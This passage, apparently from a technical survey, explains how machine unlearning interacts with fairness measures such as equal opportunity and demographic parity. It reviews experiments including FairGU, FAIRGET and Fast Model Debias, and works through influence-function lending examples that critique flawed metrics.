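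They solve this by adding a term to Δ. Besides the slope of the deleted person's own prediction loss, Δ now includes the slope of the whole penalty with her in the data minus its slope without her. They then take the Newton step as before. For a linear model, the penalty is quadratic in the parameters, so the step handles it exactly, as it did for the average of 2, 4 and 9, and only the prediction loss causes an error.

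The main experiments used a version for equalized odds, which adds pairs of unqualified people inside the same square. If qualified people score higher in group a and unqualified people score higher in group b, the differences can cancel, and the penalty can be zero even when the groups differ in both error rates. The equal opportunity version avoids this cancellation, though equal average scores still don't guarantee equal true positive rates.

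They also proved a bound on the equalized odds gap, measured as the average of the absolute gaps in true and false positive rates:

gap of the updated model ≤ gap of the retrained model + c × D.

D is the largest share of the space of possible applicants on which the two models could disagree, and c accounts for applicants clustering in that region. As the dataset grows, D shrinks to zero. The same argument applies to the gap in true positive rates alone. But the bound covers only the approximation error. If retraining without the deleted people would widen the gap by 20 points, the updated model could also widen it by 20 points and still satisfy the bound.

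The guarantee is also weaker for small groups. One of the terms that determine D is inversely proportional to the square of the size of the deleted person's group, so it is 81 times as large for a group of 100 as for a group of 900.

### Random, minority and majority deletion

Oesterling and colleagues tested their method with logistic regression on COMPAS, Adult and a survey of American high school students, using race as the protected attribute. They deleted up to 20% of the training data at random and repeated each experiment five times. The updated model's equalized odds gap stayed close to that of a model retrained with the penalty. The gaps were larger for SISA and the ordinary Newton update, which had no penalty. The ordinary Newton update closely matched ordinary retraining, while SISA was more variable and sometimes had a larger gap than retraining.

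The researchers report the same pattern for equal opportunity, but the appendix gives only plots, without numbers. The method's advantage over the others therefore shows mainly that training with a fairness penalty narrows the gap and that the update preserves this benefit. Accuracy fell only slightly, with the updated fair model right 64.2% of the time after a fifth of the COMPAS data was deleted, compared with 65.4% for an ordinary retrained model.

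The results were similar when all the deletions came from the majority. When they all came from the minority, the equalized odds gap on Adult unexpectedly shrank for the models without a penalty. The researchers suggest that a model can generalise better after losing some of its data, especially if the deleted records were outliers. A model with fewer minority records may instead rely more on patterns from the majority, which may have happened to suit qualified members of the minority better. Deletion by a disadvantaged group doesn't always hurt that group, so a developer has to measure the effect.

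The minority makes up only 10% of Adult, so deleting 10% of the dataset from that group removes practically all of it. The fairness penalty then had almost no pairs left to compare, and the fair models' results varied widely between runs. Overall accuracy did not reveal the loss of minority data, because most of the people in such a dataset belong to the majority. Ordinary models scored 82.1% with the full data and 82.2% after retraining with almost no minority records.

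Deletion can also prompt more deletion, as Oesterling and colleagues point out, because a group that loses records may get worse predictions, which gives its remaining members a reason to delete their data. Like Zhang, they chose whom to delete by group, regardless of outcome, so their experiments don't cover the case in which the creditworthy members of one group leave.

### Deleting people from a social network

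*FairGU* (Luo, Qing and colleagues, 2026) measured both equal opportunity and demographic parity in graph neural networks, which predict something about a person from her own features and those of the people linked to her. Deleting someone also deletes her links, so the predictions about her contacts can change.

FairGU trains the network to make race or another protected attribute hard to recover from its internal representation. To delete people's data, it shrinks the parameters that matter much more for that data than for the training set as a whole. For example, if a parameter's importance is 4 for the deleted data and 0.5 for the whole training set, the basic setting reduces it to an eighth of its value.

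The researchers deleted 5% of the people in each of three datasets. One of these, Income, is a network built from the Adult dataset by linking similar people. Its task was to predict who had a high income, and the groups were defined by race. The table shows the absolute gaps after deletion for five of the methods.

| Method | Accuracy | Demographic parity gap | Equal opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
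| GraphEraser, a version of SISA for graphs | 79.3% | 10.8 points | 11.3 points |
| IDEA, an approximate method | 79.5% | 9.0 points | 15.2 points |
| FairGNN, updated with IDEA | 79.2% | 7.3 points | 28.3 points |
| FairAC, updated with IDEA | 76.6% | 6.0 points | 6.9 points |
| FairGU | 80.4% | 0.4 points | 1.3 points |

FairGNN, a debiasing method for graphs, had a smaller gap in selection rates than IDEA alone, but its gap in true positive rates was almost twice as large. An auditor who measured only demographic parity would have called FairGNN an improvement.

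FairGU did best on both measures, including on the two other datasets, from the Slovak social network Pokec. Most of this advantage seems to come from the fairness component of its training. Without that component, its equal opportunity gaps on the two Pokec datasets were 8.7 and 5.4 points, compared with 1.5 and 0.6 for the full method.

Luo and colleagues conclude that existing unlearning methods for graphs often make models less fair. Their results don't establish this, because the table has no row for a model before deletion or for one retrained without the deleted people's data. The models that went through unlearning may have had larger gaps simply because nobody had trained them to be fair.

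### When group and outcome both affect who leaves

FAIRGET, a benchmark that Orsingher and colleagues released in July 2026, tests the more dangerous kind of deletion. It contains 4,000 invented people with generated photographs, half for training and deletion and half for testing fairness. Researchers train a language model that accepts images to answer questions about the people in the first half, such as their politics or net worth. They then delete the data of people who share both a visible attribute and an answer, such as men with right-wing views.

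Fairness here means demographic parity, where a model assigns a label such as "right-wing" to unseen faces at the same rate in each group. The next table shows the gap in these rates for two models, before deletion and after retraining without half of the people in the named group.

| Half of this group deleted | Model | Gap before | Gap after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right-wing men | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 4.3 points | 30.4 points |
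| Right-wing men | Idefics3-8B | 7.1 points | 22.0 points |
| Adults with low net worth | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 4.4 points | 17.7 points |
| Adults with low net worth | Idefics3-8B | 0.8 points | 13.0 points |
| Tall women | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7.0 points | 14.9 points |
| Single Asians | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 4.6 points | 6.4 points |

The gap widened in every row, and no approximation was involved. In a simplified example where half of all men are right-wing, deleting the data of half of those right-wing men leaves a third of the remaining men right-wing. A model retrained on the remaining data would therefore learn that men are usually not right-wing, and so would a model that had unlearned the deleted data perfectly.

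FAIRGET therefore departs from the usual standard by setting the target for the fairness gap at zero, while still scoring forgetting against the retrained model. A method must both unlearn and debias to do well. The researchers' own method, FAUN, removes directions associated with the dominant group from the model's internal activations, then uses the edited activations to unlearn. When FAUN deleted right-wing men from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model's gap was only 0.2 points. But the model still answered 35% of questions about the deleted people correctly, compared with 17% for the retrained model and 75% for the original.

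They also tested the method from *Group-Robust Machine Unlearning* (De Min et al., 2025), which was designed for image classifiers. During unlearning, it weakens the statistical link between image features and group membership, which requires knowing each person's group. In the same test, it forgot as much as retraining did, and its gap was 13.6 points, less than half of the retrained model's. In the test with Idefics3-8B and adults with low net worth, however, its gap was 12.8 points, almost the same as after retraining.

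A small gap in selection rates can also mean that the model has stopped working. One method trains the model to reply that it doesn't know. When the researchers used it to delete the data of adults with low net worth from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the gap was 0.04 points, but the model's accuracy on questions about the remaining people fell from 67% to 17%.

FAIRGET assigns political views at random, so measuring equal opportunity as well would add little for politics. A new face carries no information about a person's views, so right-wing men and other men would be equally likely to be labelled "right-wing", and each sex's true positive rate would equal its selection rate apart from chance. For real people, whose features do predict outcomes, the gap in true positive rates can differ from the gap in selection rates as much as it did for FairGNN.

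### Forgetting a category

*Bias Redistribution in Visual Machine Unlearning* concerns a different kind of forgetting, which deletes no training data. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, sorted photographs of faces into young women, young men, old women and old men. The researchers then disabled the category "young woman". In the smallest CLIP model, the share of old women labeled correctly rose from 26% to 97%, presumably because the model could no longer mislabel them as young women. CLIP now tended to label young women "old woman", since it represents women of different ages as more alike than young people of different sexes.

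According to the paper, the "demographic parity gap" rose from 73 to 97 points. This gap is the largest difference in accuracy between groups, and it includes young women, whose accuracy is zero by design. Among the other three groups, the published figures imply that the largest difference fell from 67 points to 52. The paper's gap measures neither demographic parity nor equal opportunity, because both compare how often different groups get the same favourable decision, and here each group has its own correct label.

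### Requests that respond to one another

All these experiments fix the list of deletions in advance. *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning*, from October 2026, considers people who coordinate their requests, such as members of an authors' guild who vote to withdraw their work together, and people who watch how the model changes before deciding whether to delete their data. It assumes the worst case, that these people want to reduce the model's accuracy as much as possible.

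Coordination helps the requesters because it shows them which deletions matter. In one of the paper's examples, a model memorises the correct answer for each of two equally common types of person, and guesses for a type once all of that type's records have been deleted. The requesters can delete about half of the data. They can delete every record of one type with probability 3/4 if they know which type has fewer records, and with probability 1/2 if each has to decide alone.

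The paper's experiments used an image classifier trained on 25,000 pictures. After 9,000 random deletions and retraining, its accuracy was 83.2%. Deleting the pictures that seemed most valuable to the model reduced accuracy to 81.6%, and re-estimating their value after every 1,000 deletions reduced it to 62.7%. An approximate unlearning method called SCRUB was much less affected. According to previous work cited in the paper, SISA's guarantee may not hold at all when deletion requests depend on earlier versions of the model.

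These experiments measured only accuracy, but the framework works with any measure of a model's performance, including the gap in true positive rates. Coordinated deletion requests could narrow that gap as well as widen it. Suppose that 55 of the lender's 100 low-rated borrowers in group b repaid, so it refuses everyone in the group with a low rating. If nine of the 45 defaulters have their records deleted, the apparent repayment rate rises to 55 in 91, just over 60%, and the lender starts to accept them all. Group b's true positive rate goes up, but the lender also faces more defaults than its remaining records predict.

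## Unlearning used to remove bias

Some researchers use unlearning methods to narrow the gap between true positive rates. The developer removes training examples because they widen the gap, whereas when a lender deletes a borrower's record at her request, any change in the gap is a side effect. The developer therefore judges the new model by the size of its gap rather than by comparing it with a model retrained without the examples, and may not care whether traces of them remain. But the developer must first find these examples, and retraining the model once for each candidate would take far too long.

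### How much one example contributes to the gap

Influence functions, a tool from statistics, estimate the effect of removing an example without retraining. Let θ be the model's parameters, ℓ(z) the loss on training example z, and G a smooth version of the equal opportunity gap, measured on a validation set of people outside the training data. The Newton update from the previous section estimates that removing z moves the parameters by about (1/n)H⁻¹∇ℓ(z), where n is the number of training examples and H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of their average loss. Multiplying this step by the gradient of the gap gives

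change in the gap when z is removed ≈ (1/n) × ∇G · H⁻¹∇ℓ(z).

The loss gradient, ∇ℓ(z), gives the direction in which the parameters would move if z were removed. The inverse Hessian accounts for the other examples by shrinking this movement in directions where the average loss curves steeply. The gradient of the gap, ∇G, measures how much the gap changes with each parameter.

Suppose a lender fits the score 0.5 + 0.3h + 0.2m to 100 past loans by least squares. Here h is payment history and m is the average income of the applicant's neighbourhood, both standardised and uncorrelated, so H is the identity matrix. Creditworthy people in the two groups have the same average h, but m is 1 lower on average in group b. Their average score is therefore 0.2 lower, which makes the smooth gap −0.2. Two past borrowers had a good payment history (h = 1) and lived in a poor neighbourhood (m = −1), so both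 score 0.6:

| | Borrower who defaulted | Borrower who repaid |
|---|---|---|
| Score minus outcome | +0.6 | −0.4 |
| Change in the weight on m after removal | −0.006 | +0.004 |
| Estimated gap after removal | −0.194 | −0.204 |

The defaulter's record widens the gap because it trains the model to treat people from poor neighbourhoods as bad risks. The other record narrows it. Retraining without the defaulter's record would change the gap by 0.0062, close to the estimate of 0.006. The calculation uses the groups of the people in the validation set but not those of the two borrowers, because the model doesn't use group membership.

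*On the Cause of Unfairness* (Yao and Liu, 2023) extends the formula from removing an example to altering it. The developer replaces ∇ℓ(z) with the difference between the loss gradients of the original and altered versions. If the defaulter's record were wrong and she had repaid, correcting it would narrow the gap by 0.010, more than deleting it would. It is harder to estimate what would have happened if she had belonged to the other group, because her features might have been different too. Yao and Liu estimate those features with a generative model, so the result depends on how realistic the generated borrower is.

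### Why the gap has to be smooth

The actual gap in true positive rates does not work in this formula. It changes only when someone's score crosses the threshold, so its gradient is almost always zero and every example would appear to have no influence.

Researchers therefore use a substitute measure that changes gradually. Yao and Liu compare the model's average scores for qualified people in each group, before the threshold is applied. Qiao and colleagues compare average losses. Researchers then use the substitute to judge which examples are harmful, and the resulting ranking can be wrong for the model's actual decisions. In the example above, deleting the defaulter's record shifts typical applicants' scores by at most about 0.02, so it changes the true positive rates only if a qualified applicant's score is that close to the threshold.

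Some models, such as random forests, have no gradients because they make decisions by a series of yes-or-no splits. *Example-based Explanations for Random Forests using Machine Unlearning* (2024) defines a training subset's contribution to bias by comparing the original model's bias with that of a model trained without the subset. The method looks for subsets that a few conditions can describe, which are easier for a developer to interpret than a list of individual records.

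### Approximations for deep networks

For a network with a million parameters, the Hessian has a trillion entries, and the computation needed to invert it grows with the cube of the number of parameters. Developers can avoid building the matrix by computing only its products with particular vectors. *The Approximate Fisher Influence Function* (Lev and Wilson, 2024) replaces the Hessian with a matrix that requires only first derivatives. This reduces each step of a standard procedure from about four evaluations of the model to three. The replacement also can't have negative curvature, which makes the calculation more stable.

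The formula is also doubtful for deep networks because it assumes that training reached the bottom of a bowl-shaped loss. A deep network's loss has many dips and flat stretches, and its Hessian may have no inverse. Adding a small constant to the Hessian's diagonal makes it invertible, but Wu, Kambimbi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Influence-Derived Data Perturbations Enable Machine Unlearning?* that the result is then a substitute for the change that retraining would cause. Even without that adjustment, the formula holds only if the retrained parameters are close to the original ones.

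The most common compromise is to freeze all the layers except the last, which is an ordinary linear classifier with a well-behaved loss. On the Adult data, Qiao and colleagues compared each example's estimated influence with the actual effect of leaving it out, both for logistic regression and for the last layer of a small network. The correlations were close to 1, including for their version of equal opportunity. This is good evidence for the formula in linear models, but retraining a whole network might give a different ranking because the earlier layers would also change.

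### Fast Model Debiasing

*Fast Model Debias with Machine Unlearning* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2023) turned this calculation into a debiasing method. The developer ranks the training examples by their influence on a chosen measure of bias, then removes the most harmful ones with a Newton update, as in a privacy deletion.

In the preferred version of this method, the developer collects a small set of pairs that differ only in the protected attribute, such as the same handwritten digit in two colours. The developer then updates the model's parameters as if one member of each pair had replaced the other in training, without using the training data itself. In one test, using pairs took 0.06 seconds and removing harmful training examples took 37 seconds, with similar results.

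The experiment tested three targets on images of coloured digits, where most training images of each digit had the same colour. Counterfactual bias is the average change in the model's output when only the colour changes. Gaps are on a scale from 0 to 1, so a gap of 0.2235 is about 22 percentage points.

| Target of the unlearning | Accuracy | Equal opportunity gap | Demographic parity gap | Counterfactual bias |
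|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 65.17% | 0.2235 | 0.5895 | 0.3735 |
| Equal opportunity | 71.12% | 0.0103 | 0.4217 | 0.1826 |
| Demographic parity | 71.52% | 0.0116 | 0.4026 | 0.1796 |
| Counterfactual bias | 87.90% | 0.0108 | 0.1498 | 0.1051 |

All three targets nearly eliminated the equal opportunity gap, but only the counterfactual pairs also removed most of the demographic parity gap. The paper is inconsistent about which experiment produced these results. It gives the bias ratio (the share of training images with their digit's usual colour) as 0.99, but the original model's accuracy of 65.17% matches a simpler test with a ratio of 0.95, in which logistic regression distinguished only 3s from 8s. In the main results for a ratio of 0.99, the original model's accuracy was 51.34%.

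If the simpler test is the right one, its test set was balanced, with two equally common digits in each colour. The demographic parity gap is then the average of the gaps in true and false positive rates. After unlearning aimed at equal opportunity, the false positive rates, which equal opportunity does not measure, must still have differed by more than 80 percentage points. The model recognised the favourable digit equally well in both colours, but it still mistook the other digit for it mainly in one colour.

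### Choosing a winner

On Adult, Chen and colleagues compared their method with the correction for equalized odds that Hardt and colleagues proposed:

| Groups | Method | Accuracy | Equal opportunity gap | Demographic parity measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Equalized-odds correction | 82.71% | 0.0021 | 0.5991 |
| Gender | Unlearning | 83.49% | 0.0460 | 0.1438 |
| Race | Equalized-odds correction | 83.22% | 0.0021 | 0.7288 |
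| Race | Unlearning | 83.12% | 0.0367 | 0.4219 |

The correction came much closer to equal opportunity, but unlearning did better on demographic parity. Chen and colleagues conclude that correcting for one criterion tends to worsen others, while their method improves several at once.

However, a demographic parity gap does not necessarily mean the correction failed, since any useful classifier that satisfies equalized odds must have one when base rates differ. Counting how many criteria each method wins is therefore a poor comparison, because the result depends on which criteria are in the table. A lender committed to equal opportunity should prefer the correction here, if it may lawfully use each applicant's group, while a lender that wants equal selection rates should prefer whichever method gets closest to them. Either lender should choose its criterion before seeing the results, since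 otherwise it could pick one that favours the method it already likes.

The demographic parity figures also need checking. About 31% of the men and 11% of the women in Adult have high incomes, so a classifier with 83% accuracy can't have selection rates 60 points apart for the two groups. The figure of 0.5991 therefore can't be a plain difference. It might be a ratio of selection rates, for which 1 is ideal, and unlearning would then have done worse on both criteria.

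Counterfactual bias is a weak test on the Adult dataset because the paired records differ only in recorded gender, so it misses any use a model makes of other features that reveal gender. Swapping "he" for "she" in the biographies has the same weakness.

The results for photographs of celebrities are more encouraging. The task was to recognise blonde hair, which the original model associated with women. Unlearning raised accuracy in the worst-treated group from 47% to 87%, while average accuracy fell only from 94.9% to 93.4%. Merely lowering the better-treated group's accuracy couldn't have produced the worst-treated group's gain. Unlearning took about three minutes, while the methods that retrained the model took at least six hours.

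### Why removing examples overcorrects

Deleting an example removes both its harmful and its useful effects. According to Qiao and colleagues, the examples that most widen a fairness gap are not generally the ones that reduce accuracy. In Adult, the correlation between an example's effects on demographic parity and on the loss was only −0.11. Deletion also treats borderline examples the same as extremely harmful ones, so removing many of them can reverse the gap. *Beyond Binary Erasure* (Qiao, Ding and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the same work, reports that around half of the examples in Adult and about 70% or more of the celebrity photographs widened the gap at least a little. Existing methods typically delete about 20% of examples, so most of the slightly harmful ones stay in the data.

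Their alternative is to adjust the weight of every example. A change of −1 removes an example, 0 leaves it alone, and +0.5 makes it count one and a half times. The method chooses the changes that minimise

predicted gap + λ × (sum of the squared changes in weight),

where λ discourages large adjustments. The predicted gap may not fall below zero, which would reverse the bias, and the predicted loss on the validation set may not rise.

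Suppose the gap is 5 points and the developer has three batches of training data. The table shows the effect of removing each batch and the weight changes under three rules.

| Batch | Effect of removal on the gap | Effect of removal on the loss | Delete all harmful batches | Soft weights | Soft weights, loss protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | −4 points | +1 | −1 | −0.95 | −0.79 |
| Second | −2 points | −1 | −1 | −0.48 | −0.79 |
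| Third | +1 point | 0 | 0 | +0.24 | +0.26 |
| Predicted gap | | | −1 point | 0 | 0 |

Deleting both harmful batches overshoots by 1 point, while deleting only the first would leave a gap of 1 point. When λ is small, the change in each soft weight equals the effect that removing the batch has on the gap, multiplied by the size of the gap and divided by the sum of the squared effects. For the first batch this is −4 × 5/(16 + 4 + 1) = −0.95. These weights would raise the loss because they rely heavily on removing the first batch, which is useful for prediction. The weights in the last column shift some of the reduction to the second batch, which closes the gap without changing the predicted loss.

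Qiao and colleagues compared soft weights with deletion in several unlearning algorithms, using data about income, banking, faces and toxic comments. In nearly every comparison, soft weights gave a smaller demographic parity gap and higher accuracy. The largest improvement in the gap was 98.9%, but on the Bank data, where the gaps were already only a few points. Computing the weights took 0.03% of the total time.

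The equal opportunity results are in the appendix of the earlier version. Soft weights do better there too, but the results are presented as charts and measure the difference in average loss, not in true positive rates. In these tests, the rival approach always deleted 20% of the training data. The researchers chose that figure because the benefits of deletion levelled off between 5% and 20%, while accuracy kept falling. Always deleting 20% is likely to overcorrect in some cases, so part of the advantage of soft weights may come from having a stopping point, which a developer could also add to deletion.

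They also proved that, to a first approximation, some set of weights improves both fairness and accuracy, as long as the two goals don't move the parameters along the same line and the training examples are numerous and varied enough. With enough varied examples, suitable weights can move the parameters in any direction, including one that helps both goals. But the method is then no longer really about forgetting, because it uses the examples to adjust the model towards a smaller gap.

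### When the data go and the bias stays

*Bias-Aware Machine Unlearning*, from September 2025, tested several methods on three image tasks. In one, the model identified bird species in photographs grouped by the distance from which they were taken. Every method cut the demographic parity gap by 89% to 95%, but the effect on the equalized odds gap ranged from a 52% reduction to an 11% increase. The researchers warn that gains in demographic parity may be superficial, because groups with similar prediction rates can still have unequal error rates.

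Another task was to detect smiles in photographs of celebrities, with men and women as the groups. The developer removed a biased subset of the training data.

| Model | Test accuracy | Accuracy on removed data | Change in demographic parity gap | Change in equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.2% | 96.0% | | |
| Retrained without the subset | 92.3% | 87.3% | +30% | −2% |
| Gradient ascent | 50.9% | 3.4% | −97% | −98% |
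| LoRA | 88.3% | 70.5% | +12% | −19% |
| SCRUB | 91.0% | 79.2% | −58% | +71% |

Retraining, the only method here certain to have removed the data's influence, widened the demographic parity gap and barely changed the equalized odds gap. The model evidently learned much the same association from the rest of the data, so even perfect unlearning of this subset would not have removed the bias.

Gradient ascent, which adjusts the parameters to maximize the loss on the removed data, almost closed both gaps, but it did so by reducing the model's accuracy on a yes-or-no question to about chance. SCRUB, which trains a copy of the model to produce different outputs from a reference model on the removed data, improved one criterion and worsened the other.

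The study nevertheless gave gradient ascent its highest overall score on this task. That score combines accuracy, fairness, privacy, speed and forgetting, and it measures forgetting as

1 − (accuracy on removed data ÷ the retrained model's accuracy on removed data).

A model that behaved exactly like the retrained one would score zero for forgetting, while gradient ascent scores 0.96 because it gets nearly everything in the subset wrong. Low accuracy on the deleted examples is the wrong goal, since a retrained model can often still predict them. Wu and colleagues point out that when the deleted examples are a random sample, a much lower accuracy can mean that the updated model is further from the retrained one. The subset here wasn't random, but the retrained model still got 87% of it right.

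The same study also independently tested an adapted version of Fast Model Debiasing. The method did well on the bird photographs, but it increased both gaps by 35% in the third task, where the researchers had added a red patch to half of the training images of birds. They had built the counterfactual images by covering the patch, and they suspect that the absence of a patch then became a new clue.

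### When the bias goes and the data stay

Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Easy to Learn, Yet Hard to Forget*, trained models on data where an irrelevant feature nearly always accompanied a class, such as water behind waterbirds. When they used standard unlearning methods to make the models forget the class, the models instead lost much of their reliance on the background and became better at recognising waterbirds photographed on land.

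An auditor would see less bias, but the models could still recognise the class they were supposed to forget. A retrained model recognised none of the waterbirds in the forget set, while models unlearned with existing methods recognised between 18% and 88% of them. Kwon and colleagues call this "shortcut unlearning". Using a simple classifier, they confirmed that the background had become harder to predict from the models' internal representations.

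Removing the data's influence from a model and reducing the model's bias are separate results, and neither is evidence for the other because either can happen alone.

### Other ways to get a smaller gap

A method that chooses which examples to unlearn by their effect on a validation set can also fit random variation in that set. Suppose a lender's model has equal true positive rates for groups a and b among applicants in general, but in the validation set group b's rate is 6 points lower by chance. Unlearning until the measured gap is zero raises group b's rate by about 6 points relative to group a's. If that change carries over to new applicants, it creates a gap of about 6 points in favor of group b, which the validation set would not show.

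The test set should play no part in choosing the examples, the weights or the number of deletions. Qiao and colleagues used separate validation and test sets. Chen and colleagues split their pairs off from the test set, so their method learned from data that resembled the final test data. A fair comparison would give competing methods the same advantage.

Levelling down is another possibility. *Bias Redistribution in Visual Machine Unlearning*, described in the previous section, included one method that narrowed the gap in accuracy between groups. To make CLIP forget the category "young woman", it removed from every image the direction that best separated young women from the other groups. The published figures imply these accuracies for the smallest model:

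| Group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Young women | 99% | 64% |
| Young men | 92% | 63% |
| Old women | 26% | 26% |
| Old men | 45% | 11% |

The largest gap between groups fell from 73 points to 53, but no group improved and three lost about 30 points or more. The model still recognised most of the young women it was meant to forget.

### What would count as removal

A developer who wants to show that a model no longer depends on certain examples has to compare it with models retrained without them, or test whether an attacker can tell that those examples were in the training data. Most of the fairness studies don't attempt this. Qiao and colleagues say that unlearning is "a means, not an end" in their work, and that tests of forgetting can't show that a model has become fairer.

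Their methods aren't designed to pass such tests. Soft weighting leaves most examples with some influence and increases the influence of others. Fast Model Debiasing with counterfactual pairs doesn't delete any of the data the model trained on. Both usually update only the last layer, so the earlier layers keep whatever they learned from the harmful examples. A developer who later fits a new last layer to the same features could bring the gap back, much as refitting the occupation classifier did after LEACE.

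An influence calculation doesn't guarantee removal, even when that is its purpose. Wu and colleagues tested a method that uses influence estimates to alter training images so that a short update on them would imitate deletion. In all three main runs, the updated model remained further from the retrained model than models from two existing unlearning methods did. Their audit also found that the published code never changed the labels, because the changes it tried to make were too small for the number format. The experiment covered only random deletions and one way of using influence estimates, and other ways may do better.

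A lender that only wants to treat creditworthy applicants equally may not need proof that unlearning removed a record's influence from its model. But if it "unlearned" a borrower's record to narrow the gap in true positive rates and she later requests erasure under Article 17 of the GDPR, it can't claim that the earlier unlearning already removed her data's influence.
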